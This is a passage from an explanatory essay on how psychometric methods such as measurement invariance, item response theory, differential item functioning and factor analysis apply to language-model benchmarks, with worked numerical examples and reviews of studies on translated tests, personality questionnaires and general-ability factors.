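A claim about all reasonable harnesses needs another term in the formula, σ²_h / n_h, where n_h is the number of harnesses. Here n_h is 1 and σ²_h is unknown. If scores in different harnesses had a standard deviation of ten points, which is plausible given the results on CORE-Bench, the standard error of the original test would be

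√(0.00195 + 0.01) = 0.109,

or 10.9 points instead of 4.4. Using ten wordings would reduce it only to 10.4. An evaluator who has tested one harness should therefore name it in the claim, which makes the harness a fixed facet and removes the unknown term.

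## Comparing models, languages and people on the same test

People use scores to compare one model with another, a model's English with its Spanish, or a model with humans. Suppose the school's pupils take the same 200 questions and average 130, while the model scores 140. If the marking is correct, the model answered more of these questions correctly than the average pupil. To conclude that it is better at mathematics, we must also assume that the questions measure the same ability, on the same scale, in the pupils and the model.

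That assumption could easily be false. Suppose half the questions are short with awkward numbers, and half are long stories with easy numbers.

| | 100 short questions | 100 long questions | Total | Expected total with 150 short and 50 long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pupil | 80 | 50 | 130 | 145 |
| Model | 50 | 90 | 140 | 120 |

The model scores higher than the average pupil on one mixture of questions and lower on the other. Neither has become better or worse at mathematics, so the ranking depends on which mixture the test author chose.

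### What measurement invariance requires

The psychometrician William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993. As Tom Sühr and colleagues state it in *Position*, a test is invariant if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every ability level y and every group g. Here X is the set of item scores, ξ is the ability, and F is the distribution of the scores. In words, once we know someone's ability, learning which group they belong to tells us nothing more about how they are likely to score. Groups can still have different average scores, but only because their abilities differ. A test can also meet this condition while measuring the wrong thing equally well in every group, so invariance is necessary for a valid comparison but not sufficient.

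Nobody can observe ability directly, so psychologists test the condition through a model of how ability produces scores. The usual one is the linear *factor model*,

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where Xᵢ is the score on item i. The *intercept* αᵢ is the expected score at ability zero, the *loading* λᵢ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and εᵢ is noise. Researchers then distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

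| Level | What must be the same in every group | What an evaluator can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which ability | The broad structure, but no numbers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How ability relates to other things, such as model size |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average abilities |
| Strict | The variance of the noise as well | The spread and precision of the groups' raw scores |

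Suppose one unit of ability adds 10 points to a score in both English and Spanish, but Spanish scores are 12 points lower at every level of ability. The test has metric but not scalar invariance because the loadings are equal but the intercepts differ. An evaluator could compare two models' Spanish scores, but could not conclude from a model's lower Spanish score that it is worse at mathematics in Spanish. Meredith's definition covers the whole distribution of scores, including its spread, so it requires strict invariance under this factor model.

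*Multi-group factor analysis* tests the levels in order. The researcher fits the model to both groups at once, first requiring only the same structure, then the same loadings, then the same intercepts, then the same noise. Each added requirement makes the model fit the data a little worse. A common measure of fit is the *comparative fit index* (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as substitutes for survey respondents, gives a widely used rule from Cheung and Rensvold that a drop in CFI of more than 0.01 is evidence against the added requirement. If the CFI fell from 0.960 to 0.955 with equal loadings and then to 0.920 with equal intercepts, the researcher would accept metric invariance and reject scalar invariance.

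### Items that are harder for one group

The linear model suits ratings better than right-or-wrong answers, because it can predict a chance of success above 100%. *Item response theory* avoids this in the same way as the mixed model that Keller and colleagues used. Its simplest version, the *Rasch model*, is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ − b)]),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

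If an item has a difficulty of 0 in English and 0.5 in translation, perhaps because the translator used a rarer word for the "change" from a purchase, a model with an ability of 0 answers the English version correctly 50% of the time and the translation about 38% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38. This 12-point gap, with no difference in ability, is an example of *differential item functioning* (DIF), in which an item is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. Here the groups are the two language versions of the test.

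Richer versions of the theory add two more properties of an item:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)]).

The *discrimination* a is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and c is the chance that a very weak test-taker gets it right, for instance by guessing. With four options and c = 0.25, the two versions of the example item would have success rates of about 62% and 53%, so the multiple-choice format would make the translation's effect look smaller.

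It is much harder to detect a translation that makes every item harder by the same amount, s. In the formula,

θ − (b + s) = (θ − s) − b.

The left side describes a model with the same ability taking harder items, and the right side describes a less able model taking the original items. Both give the same chance of success on every item, so no amount of data from these items can distinguish them.

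The same ambiguity affects claims about single items. Suppose nine items appear 0.5 harder in translation and a tenth appears 1.5 harder. The model's ability may be the same in both languages, with all ten items harder. Its ability may be 0.5 lower, with only the tenth item harder. It may even be 1.5 lower, with the tenth item unchanged and the other nine easier than in English. The data fit all three explanations equally well, though the second is attractive because it requires a change in only one item.

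To choose between them, an evaluator needs *anchor items*, which are known to work the same way in both languages. If the model does equally well on the anchors in both languages, its ability is the same in both, and the drop on the other items comes from the translation. Bare calculations such as 48 × 15 are plausible anchors because they have no words to translate. But they test only arithmetic, so they can't show whether the model is equally good at turning a story into a calculation in both languages.

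A model's trouble reading Swahili would distort its score on a test of mathematical reasoning, but should lower its score on a test of how well it can help Swahili-speaking pupils.

### The same questions in eleven languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied these methods to two translated benchmarks. They tested 102 models on MGSM's 250 grade-school problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. They then fitted the item response models separately in each language and compared the results.

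Items that were hard in one language tended to be hard in others, but the average rank correlation between languages was only about 0.5 on both benchmarks. On MGSM, it ranged from 0.72 for German and Russian to 0.19 for French and Telugu. Discrimination hardly carried over between languages, with an average correlation of about 0.1. Noise doesn't seem to explain the low correlation, because discrimination estimates from two random halves of the models, tested in the same language, correlated at about 0.6.

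Dhar and colleagues looked for DIF using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks changed least across languages. Relative to these anchors, an average of 48.3% of the remaining MGSM items were significantly harder or easier than in English. On Global MMLU the average was 31.8%, but it reached 69% for Swahili. The average shift was large on both benchmarks, at more than one unit of difficulty.

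These percentages leave out the anchors, the items chosen for being stable. On MGSM, 48.3% of the 187 tested items is about 90 items, or 36% of the full 250. Translation may also affect the anchors. If it made every item equally harder, the ranks would stay the same and the anchors would still look perfectly stable. The study is therefore good evidence that translation affects some items much more than others, but it can't show how much harder a translated test is overall.

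Dhar and colleagues advise evaluators to expect more stable results from science questions than from others. Difficulty ranks were more similar across languages in science and medicine (an average correlation of 0.59, against 0.49 elsewhere). But of Global MMLU's six subject areas, science, technology and mathematics had the highest share of items with DIF, at 45%, and the humanities had the lowest, at 24%. This conflict may arise because ranks can stay similar despite large shifts in difficulty if the items' difficulties are far enough apart. An evaluator who needs particular questions to work the same way in translation should check them individually, even in mathematics.

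Translation, like rewording, can change models' scores more than their ranking. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the cultural values of 20 models using scenarios with two defensible choices each, and gave 11 of the models the same scenarios in Russian. The models kept roughly the same order across languages, topics and assigned roles, even when their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale.

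Comparing languages is even harder if they were tested on different benchmarks. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) used a mixed model to separate the effects of language, task and model. Haitian Creole then fell from among the ten best-served languages to 34th, because its only test was easy.

### One benchmark for differently trained models

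A test may also work differently for two models that answer in the same language. *Position* gives the example of MMLU, which has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Suppose a developer trains a model further on legal texts and its accuracy in law rises by ten percentage points, a gain of about 176 correct answers. Its accuracy in chemistry would have to fall by 58 percentage points to cancel that gain. Few people would say that the model has become more generally intelligent, even though its overall score has risen.

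In item response theory terms, the law questions have become easier for this model than for others of equal general ability. The overall average still correctly describes accuracy on MMLU's mix of questions, but it is a poor guide for someone who needs a chemistry assistant.

This can matter even when abilities in different subjects are closely related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* analysed 14 million responses from 1,000 models and estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability on MMLU's science and technology questions and on the rest. Yet choosing the top 50 models by overall score left out 22% of the models that would have been chosen for the science questions.

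### Human questionnaires given to models

Most studies that compare people and models item by item use personality questionnaires. A common one, the BFI-2, measures five traits by asking people how much they agree with 60 statements about themselves. Half the statements are reverse-keyed, so agreeing with them lowers the trait score.

Average scores on such a test reveal little. A model that answers "agree a little" to everything gets 4 out of 5 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones, which averages to 3. In a sample that *Position* cites, human averages on the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66. The model would score much like an ordinary person even though it ignored what the statements said.

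Sühr and colleagues looked instead at how the answers varied together. They gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times and compared the results with published figures for 470 people. One statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 for people but 0.25 for GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in people's answers to the statement and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. GPT-4's answers were about as closely related to neuroticism (0.24) as to open-mindedness.

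This is an illustration rather than a full test of invariance. It concerns one statement and one model from 2023, and the analysis had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 always answered them the same way. In addition, the 470 people have different personalities, whereas the 100 runs come from one model and differ because its outputs are partly random. Answers from one person who took the test 100 times might not reproduce the five traits either.

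Other studies have found similar failures with more models and questionnaires. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared three models with people on two personality questionnaires and concluded that the questionnaires did not validly measure similar traits in the models. Münker's *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* found that none of six models reproduced the four styles of humour that one questionnaire measures in people. This is a failure at the configural level, so it would make little sense to compare the models' scores on those styles with people's.

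One cause is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) scored 56 models twice, once from the ordinary statements and once from the reversed ones. If a trait produces the answers, the two scores should match. The paper concludes that response bias, rather than any trait, accounts for most of the models' apparent consistency.

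Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on a questionnaire's quality, can miss these problems. It rises with the average correlation between a test's items, and researchers take a high value to mean that the test is reliable. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), that average correlation was typically 0.36 for models that generate text, compared with 0.22 for 263 people. On a 12-item scale, this would give an alpha of about 0.87 for the models and 0.77 for the people, so the test would look more reliable for the models.

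The pattern of correlations was less human than their strength. *Tucker's congruence coefficient* compares two sets of loadings, a and b:

φ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The congruence coefficient equals 1 if the loadings are proportional, and researchers usually require at least 0.85 to call two structures fairly similar. A sample of 100 people scored 0.97 against the human structure, and the median text-generating model scored 0.82. The 14 systems that the paper calls decision models scored between 0.39 and 0.79, because their answers followed one general direction instead of the questionnaire's separate scales.

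There is also some evidence that the method of questioning is part of the problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study by Ye and colleagues that analysed models' free text instead of their ratings and largely recovered the structure of a well-known theory of human values. A failed questionnaire may therefore show only that models respond oddly to rating scales.

Similar doubts arise with tests of ability, even though a tendency to agree can't produce a high score on questions with right answers, such as those in mathematics. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* tested 18 models on school questions in reading, American history and economics. The models' responses did not correlate very strongly with students', and the paper advises against using models to try out new exam questions.

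*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 models with people on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In one of these, the *n-back* task, the test-taker sees a series of items and reports when one matches the item a fixed number of steps earlier. Both people and models were more likely to report a false match for an item that had appeared at the wrong distance than for a control item. But the models also reported far more false matches than people did for ordinary items that matched nothing. An evaluator who checked only whether models show the human effect would have missed this difference in their mistakes.

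### How much invariance a comparison needs

Full invariance is so rare in practice that some researchers doubt whether comparisons should depend on it. The dispute is mostly about surveys that compare countries. It is about whether to require invariance at all, not just the strictest level, since even defenders of the requirement usually accept scalar invariance as enough for comparing averages.

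Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021) that failed invariance tests are often a mathematical effect of scales with fixed endpoints. When a group's average is close to the top of a scale, its answers can't vary much, so the items correlate weakly even if everyone understands them the same way. They would rather check whether a country's score relates to other measures as theory predicts.

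The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks. In the Rasch model, the chance of success, P, rises with ability at a rate of P(1 − P). This rate is 0.25 for a group of models that get an item right half the time, but only about 0.05 for a group that gets it right 95% of the time. A linear factor analysis would find very different loadings in the two groups and reject metric invariance, although the item works the same way for both.

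Bart Meuleman and colleagues pointed out in their reply, *Why Measurement Invariance Is Important in Comparative Research*, that factor models designed for categories, rather than continuous scores, already deal with the endpoint problem. They also argued that comparing a score with outside measures presupposes that the score is comparable. The 12-point Spanish penalty supports this second objection. Subtracting 12 points from every Spanish score doesn't change how those scores correlate with anything else among the models that took the Spanish test, so the correlations would look fine even though the comparison with English was wrong.

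Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke objected to the requirement on different grounds in 2023, arguing that statistics alone can't establish whether a difference in how an item works is a bias or a legitimate part of what the test measures. Removing every item that works differently also changes the construct. If long word problems are harder for pupils than for the model, deleting them to make the comparison fair would leave a test of a narrower kind of mathematics.

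Robitzsch and Lüdtke seem right that an evaluator may sometimes keep such items, but only if the definition of the construct explains why they belong. The school could reasonably say that its pupils have to solve word problems, so the difficulty of those problems counts. It would then be comparing success on a stated mixture of questions, which is a criterion. If it said instead that the model has more mathematical ability than its pupils, it would need evidence that the questions measure that ability in both, and Meuleman and colleagues' objection would fully apply.

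### Why models are unusual test-takers

Psychologists developed these methods for tests with perhaps 60 questions and thousands of test-takers. AI benchmarks often have far more questions than test-takers. For example, an online book from the Stanford AIMS Lab lists a set of results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 48 models and 12,257 questions. The results of 48 models can vary in at most 47 independent ways, so researchers can't use them to determine the detailed structure of 12,257 questions without strong extra assumptions.

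Adding more models helps less than it seems to, because many are relatives. *Position* notes that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but that many of them came from a few pre-trained ones. The statistician Leslie Kish's *design effect*, which Didenko and colleagues recommend considering, shows how much this can matter. If test-takers come in families of n, and members of a family have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth its size divided by

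1 + ρ(n − 1).

A hundred models from ten families of ten, with a within-family correlation of 0.8, provide about as much information as 12 independent models (100/8.2). The eleven-language study probably also includes many related models, so its tests may overstate statistical significance.

Models from different developers can also share training data. If a test question is in only some models' training data, it is easier for those models than for others of equal ability, so contamination is a form of DIF. Contamination can also look like a translation problem. MGSM's questions come from GSM8K, which has been public in English since 2021. A model that has memorized a question in English but not in Telugu will do worse in Telugu, even if the translation is perfect. Writing new questions in both languages would show how much of the gap comes from memorization.

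The most basic problem is that models have no natural population. The makers of the BFI-2 could define their population as English-speaking adults and recruit a sample. An evaluator of models has to decide whether the test-takers are many different models, many runs of one model, or one model playing many characters, and each choice changes what the results mean. *Position* lists this among the problems researchers must solve before they can design valid tests for AI. The results may also go out of date quickly. The item difficulties in the eleven-language study come from models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and Dhar and colleagues warn that larger models could change which questions count as hard.

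Unlike psychologists testing two groups of children, evaluators of models can control what their test-takers are taught, as Janeiro and colleagues did with their English and Spanish models. This control doesn't guarantee equal ability, because a model might learn less from one language than from the other, but it rules out one major explanation for a gap in scores, which anchor items alone could not do.

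## Testing whether several benchmarks measure one ability

Suppose the invented model passes every check so far. It gets about 140 of the 200 items right in any wording, format or harness, and the items work the same way for every test-taker. The evaluator then has a stable score but still doesn't know whether it reflects skill at school word problems, at mathematical reasoning, or at exams of any kind.

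To choose between these explanations, the evaluator needs results from other tests. When people call someone a good reasoner, they expect that person to do well at arithmetic, logic puzzles and legal cases, and perhaps to have a good memory. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that people expect the same of a language model when someone calls it a good reasoner. The claim that a model can reason therefore implies a pattern of results across many tests.

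### Three accounts of validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the *nomological* account of construct validity in 1955. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its nomological network, the set of laws that relate it to other constructs and to observations. "Reasoning" is then whatever has the right relations to solving syllogisms, working memory and so on. A reasoning test is valid if its scores relate to other measurements as the network predicts.

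Under Messick's *inferential* account, which Michael Kane later refined, the evaluator must give evidence for each conclusion drawn from a score and consider the consequences of using the score. Under Borsboom's *causal* account, the construct must exist and cause the differences in scores.

The accounts can disagree about the same test. A reasoning test might correlate with everything it should, but only because models trained on more data do better at every task. That test could satisfy Cronbach and Meehl but would fail Borsboom's condition, because the differences in scores come from the amount of training and not from a reasoning ability. For Kane, the test's validity would depend on what someone wanted to conclude from the scores, which might justify predicting results on another test but not explaining them.

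Freiesleben argues that the nomological account suits language models best. The causal account requires evidence that a model has reasoning as an internal attribute, and it is unclear what that would mean. Researchers studying models' inner workings have found mechanisms for narrow concepts and tasks, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, but not for a capability as broad as reasoning. A defender of the causal account could reply that we should then stop attributing capabilities to models, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

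Freiesleben objects that the inferential account doesn't help anyone work out what reasoning is. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. An evaluator can therefore define reasoning with a network and still justify each conclusion separately, as Salaudeen and colleagues recommend.

Borsboom objected that a network can pin down few, if any, psychological terms unambiguously. Freiesleben replies that psychologists work with networks of few constructs because it is hard to test the same people on many, and that it is easy to run a model on extra benchmarks. But extra benchmarks wouldn't expose the test in the example above if more training raised those scores too. Freiesleben accepts Borsboom's point that correlations don't establish a cause, and claims only that they partly justify using the vocabulary of human psychology for models.

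### From a definition to a set of tests

Freiesleben's procedure has four steps, with reasoning as the example.

1. Write down the network before building any test. Freiesleben takes it from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a widely used account of human abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor, *g*, at the top. Reasoning is a weighted combination of tasks such as continuing a sequence and solving syllogisms. In the example, it should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
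2. Build a benchmark for each task. For sequences, one item might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?. The items should represent the task, and the models shouldn't have seen them in training. Two independently built sequence benchmarks should agree, and if someone wants to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the scores should predict how well models do that.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, calculate it for many models, and check the predicted correlations with other capabilities.
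4. Resolve any conflict between the predictions and the data.

If a prediction fails in the last step, the failure alone doesn't show whether the benchmark or the network is wrong, and changing the network also changes what "reasoning" means. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

Freiesleben's example of a conflict is a model that reasons extremely well but has very poor working memory. One such model would be surprising, but it wouldn't refute a positive correlation, which only requires that models with better working memory tend to reason better. Since evaluators can adjust both the tests and the network, it would also help if they wrote down in advance which correlations would count as a failure.

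The CHC theory describes people, and Freiesleben admits that models' abilities may be organised differently. The argument for starting with it is that readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, argues that importing such a theory is misguided because people don't have training data that might contain the test, or scaling laws that predict their performance from their size. Kearns also describes how Ilić and Gignac tried in 2024 to sort leaderboard tasks into CHC abilities, using results from 591 models, and couldn't get an acceptable fit. That is evidence against the human network for those tasks, although it isn't a very fair test of the theory because nobody designed the leaderboard around it.

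### Two mathematics tests and a history test

The predicted correlations provide two kinds of evidence. *Convergent* evidence shows that tests of the same ability correlate with each other, and *discriminant* evidence shows that they correlate less with tests of other abilities. Suppose the evaluator gives 50 models the 200-item test, a second mathematics test and a history test. The table shows two possible sets of correlations.

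| Pair of tests | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| The two mathematics tests | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| First mathematics test and history | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Second mathematics test and history | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In pattern A, the mathematics tests agree well, which looks like good convergent evidence. But each agrees equally well with the history test. If a single ability lies behind all the scores, the correlation between tests i and j should be

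rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ,

where λ is a test's loading, its own correlation with the ability. Loadings of 0.89 for all three tests reproduce the whole of pattern A, since 0.89² ≈ 0.80. The mathematics tests have nothing in common beyond what they share with history, so the data give no reason to believe in a separate mathematical ability. The model still answers 70% of the mathematics questions, and a school that cares only about that rate loses nothing. But the evaluator can't say that the model succeeds because of an ability specific to mathematics.

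A single ability could explain Pattern B, even though the pattern looks like evidence for a separate one. Loadings of 0.95 for the mathematics tests and 0.63 for the history test give correlations of about 0.90 among the mathematics tests and 0.60 between mathematics and history. The history test might be a poor measure of the same ability. A second history test of similar quality would help to settle this. If one ability explains everything, the two history tests should correlate at only about 0.40 (0.63²). If they correlate at 0.90 instead, they share something that the mathematics tests don't, and the evaluator needs at least two abilities to explain the results.

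Small differences between correlations mean little. With 50 unrelated models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.67 to 0.88, and it would be wider if many of the models were related.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

Real benchmark results look more like pattern A than you would expect from most benchmarks' names. Researchers have looked for the abilities behind these results with *factor analysis*, which explains many scores by a few hidden factors, or with principal component analysis, a related method that doesn't separate shared variation from error. Kearns reviews early studies by Burnell and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues, and Ilić and Gignac. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) are more recent studies.

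| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 34 tasks | 33% of the shared variation, with three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | 7 benchmarks | About 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | Leaderboard tasks, mostly from MMLU | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
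| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

These percentages are less impressive than they sound. If p tests all correlate at r, the largest component explains a share of

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p.

For the three tests in pattern A, the share is (1 + 2 × 0.80)/3, or 87%. The 90% in the last row requires an average correlation of about 0.88 among just five benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, which isn't one of the five. This may be a fluke, since some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models, but it shows how much the result can depend on which benchmarks and models a study includes. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues think Burnell and colleagues found three factors, and Ilić and Gignac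 a general one, most likely because the two studies sampled different models.

Scale is the obvious alternative to a general ability as an explanation for correlated scores. Larger models tend to do better at everything, just as older children tend to be taller and to know more words, although height and vocabulary aren't one ability. Suppose a model's score on each test is s + u, where s depends only on the model's scale and u is a separate skill for each subject, unrelated to scale or to the other skills. If s has a variance of 0.8 and each u a variance of 0.2, every pair of tests correlates at 0.80, as in pattern A, but the correlation among models of the same scale is zero.

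### Kearns's model of size and ability

Kearns tried to separate scale from ability using 4,395 language models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Unlike ordinary factor analysis, Kearns's method treats each ability as depending partly on the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values), following the idea from scaling laws that size predicts performance. Kearns also replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve like those in item response theory.

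| Version of the model | Largest factor | Second largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, without size | 72% | 16% |
| S-shaped curve, without size | 41% | 37% |
| S-shaped curve, with size | 41% | 36% |

The percentages are shares of the variation that the tasks have in common. The dominant factor in the first row is already gone in the second, which includes the curve but not size. So the change in the shape of the relation seems to have broken up the factor, and adding size made almost no difference to the split. Kearns instead concludes that the dominant factor is a proxy for size, and that including size shows it to be illusory.

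The three main factors in the final version also still rise with model size, which explains 38% to 55% of the variation in each. Kearns describes them as simple counting and parsing, tasks that need some feel for meaning, and multi-step reasoning. These descriptions are plausible, but Kearns chose them after seeing the loadings, and all 19 tasks are multiple-choice and come from one collection.

A simpler calculation in the thesis is more informative about scale. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains. The rest could come from a general ability, or from things that a parameter count doesn't measure, such as the amount and quality of training data, or practice at following instructions and answering multiple-choice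 questions.

Even if scale explained all of the agreement between benchmarks, a general ability might still exist, because scale could raise scores by increasing that ability. Adjusting for scale would then remove part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Mathematical ability in people is real even though years of schooling predict it. Correlations between scores can't distinguish one general ability that grows with scale from many separate abilities that each grow with scale.

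A developer could test for a shared ability by training a model further on history alone and then testing it on both history and mathematics. If mathematics also improved, that would support a shared ability, and if only history improved, the two abilities would be at least partly separate. The general factor across models can't distinguish these cases, because it depends on how developers happened to build the models in the sample.

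The strong general factor also creates a problem for Freiesleben's example, in which the network predicts that reasoning and emotional intelligence are unrelated. If nearly all scores rise together, the two will probably correlate across models, and the prediction will fail. Evaluators who follow Freiesleben's advice to suspect the benchmarks first could then look for faults in tests that are working properly.

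### Items that draw on another ability

Total scores can't show that some items within a benchmark measure something else. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from an American non-profit research institute, looks for such items with *multidimensional item response theory*, which gives each model several abilities. In a common version with two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, the chance of success on an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)]),

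where d is the item's difficulty, and a₁ and a₂ are how strongly it draws on each ability. If a₂ is near zero, the item reveals nothing about the second ability, even if its benchmark is named after that ability.

Ai2 analysed the results of 100 open models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six benchmarks were meant to measure reasoning and ten to measure safety, but the analysis did not use this information. It produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety, and both appeared again when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. The table shows how scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension.

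| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

HarmBench's correlation with safety is negative, presumably because the direction of a hidden dimension is arbitrary, so the size of the correlation matters here. HarmBench's results match its name, but BBQ's don't. One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for age prejudice but also requires the model to keep track of who did what. A low BBQ score may therefore come from poor reading as much as from prejudice. WMDP scores fall as general reasoning rises, because the benchmark counts dangerous knowledge as a failure and stronger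 models know more.

Parts of a benchmark can also measure something different from the rest. HarmBench's requests for copyrighted song lyrics were much less related to safety than its other questions. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 items are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too often, and these were more closely related to reasoning than to safety.

The dimensions depend on the mixture of benchmarks, as Ai2 acknowledges. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 192 models on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks and found that it needed three safety abilities, not one, to summarise them. The two results may be compatible, since the contrast between safety and reasoning could hide smaller differences among safety tests when both kinds are analysed together. The mixture also prevents *BenchMIRT* from ruling out a separate mathematical ability, because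 only one of its 16 benchmarks was devoted to mathematics and there was no second to compare it with.

People must also decide what each dimension in this kind of analysis represents. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension was too few to explain results on a single benchmark, HarmBench, but the method didn't reveal which constructs the additional dimensions represented. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which psychologists developed the standard methods. The models in *BenchMIRT* all date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones could produce different dimensions.

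### Uneven performance within a benchmark

A benchmark can also mislead when one topic dominates it. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) found that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, so a model that knows only biology could outscore one with broader knowledge of science.

They propose a measure called *Harmony* to show how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's topics. A program first groups the items by how similarly the model treats them. If group i contains a share wᵢ of the items and the model's accuracy on it is Aᵢ, then

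Kᵢ = exp(−[(Aᵢ − μ)/b]²), pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼKⱼ, H = −(1/log k) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Here μ is the overall accuracy, k is the number of groups, and b controls how quickly a group loses weight as its accuracy departs from μ. H is 1 if the weights pᵢ are equal, and close to 0 if one group has nearly all the weight.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. When they removed items that were too similar to others, accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high Harmony but shifted significantly on those with low Harmony. Larger models didn't consistently perform more evenly. Harmony rose with model size in the Gemma and OLMo families but fell in the Qwen and Llama families.

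However, the formula has a serious weakness, because it can give a perfect score to a model with uneven results. The invented model got 50 of 100 short questions right and 90 of 100 long ones. Both groups are 20 points from its overall accuracy of 70%, so they get equal weights and Harmony is 1. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use almost the same case, 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology, to show how an average can mislead.

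With more groups, the measure reflects unevenness but depends little on its size, because b grows with the spread of the accuracies. A model that scores 50%, 66%, 74% and 90% on four equal topics has a Harmony of 0.89, and so does one that scores 60%, 68%, 72% and 80%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked their method on data with known topics, and the estimated Harmony was close to the true value. Both values came from the same formula, so the check supports their way of grouping items but not the formula. An evaluator would do better to publish the accuracy and number of items for each topic.

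### Rating what each item demands

Factor analysis and item response theory infer abilities from how a population of models performs, so the results can change when the population does. Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026) avoid this by rating the items instead. Their method, ADeLe, scores each item from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of each of 18 abilities, such as attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of a subject. A language model assigns the scores by following written rules. The levels are based on human performance. Roughly, an item is at level 2 if at least one person in a group of 100 would almost certainly get it right, and at level 3 if that takes a group of 1,000.

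The researchers then measure how often a model succeeds at each level. Its score for an ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, so the score doesn't depend on which other models took part. Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports in *ADeLe* that the study profiled 15 models.

Separating the abilities is difficult because few items require only one. With 19 dimensions and six levels each, a full set of items would have to cover 6¹⁹ combinations, or about 600 trillion. Zhou and colleagues therefore test quantitative reasoning at level 3, for example, with items rated 3 for quantitative reasoning and no higher for anything else. If most of those items are also rated 3 for reading, the result reflects both abilities. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping demands can distort the scores.

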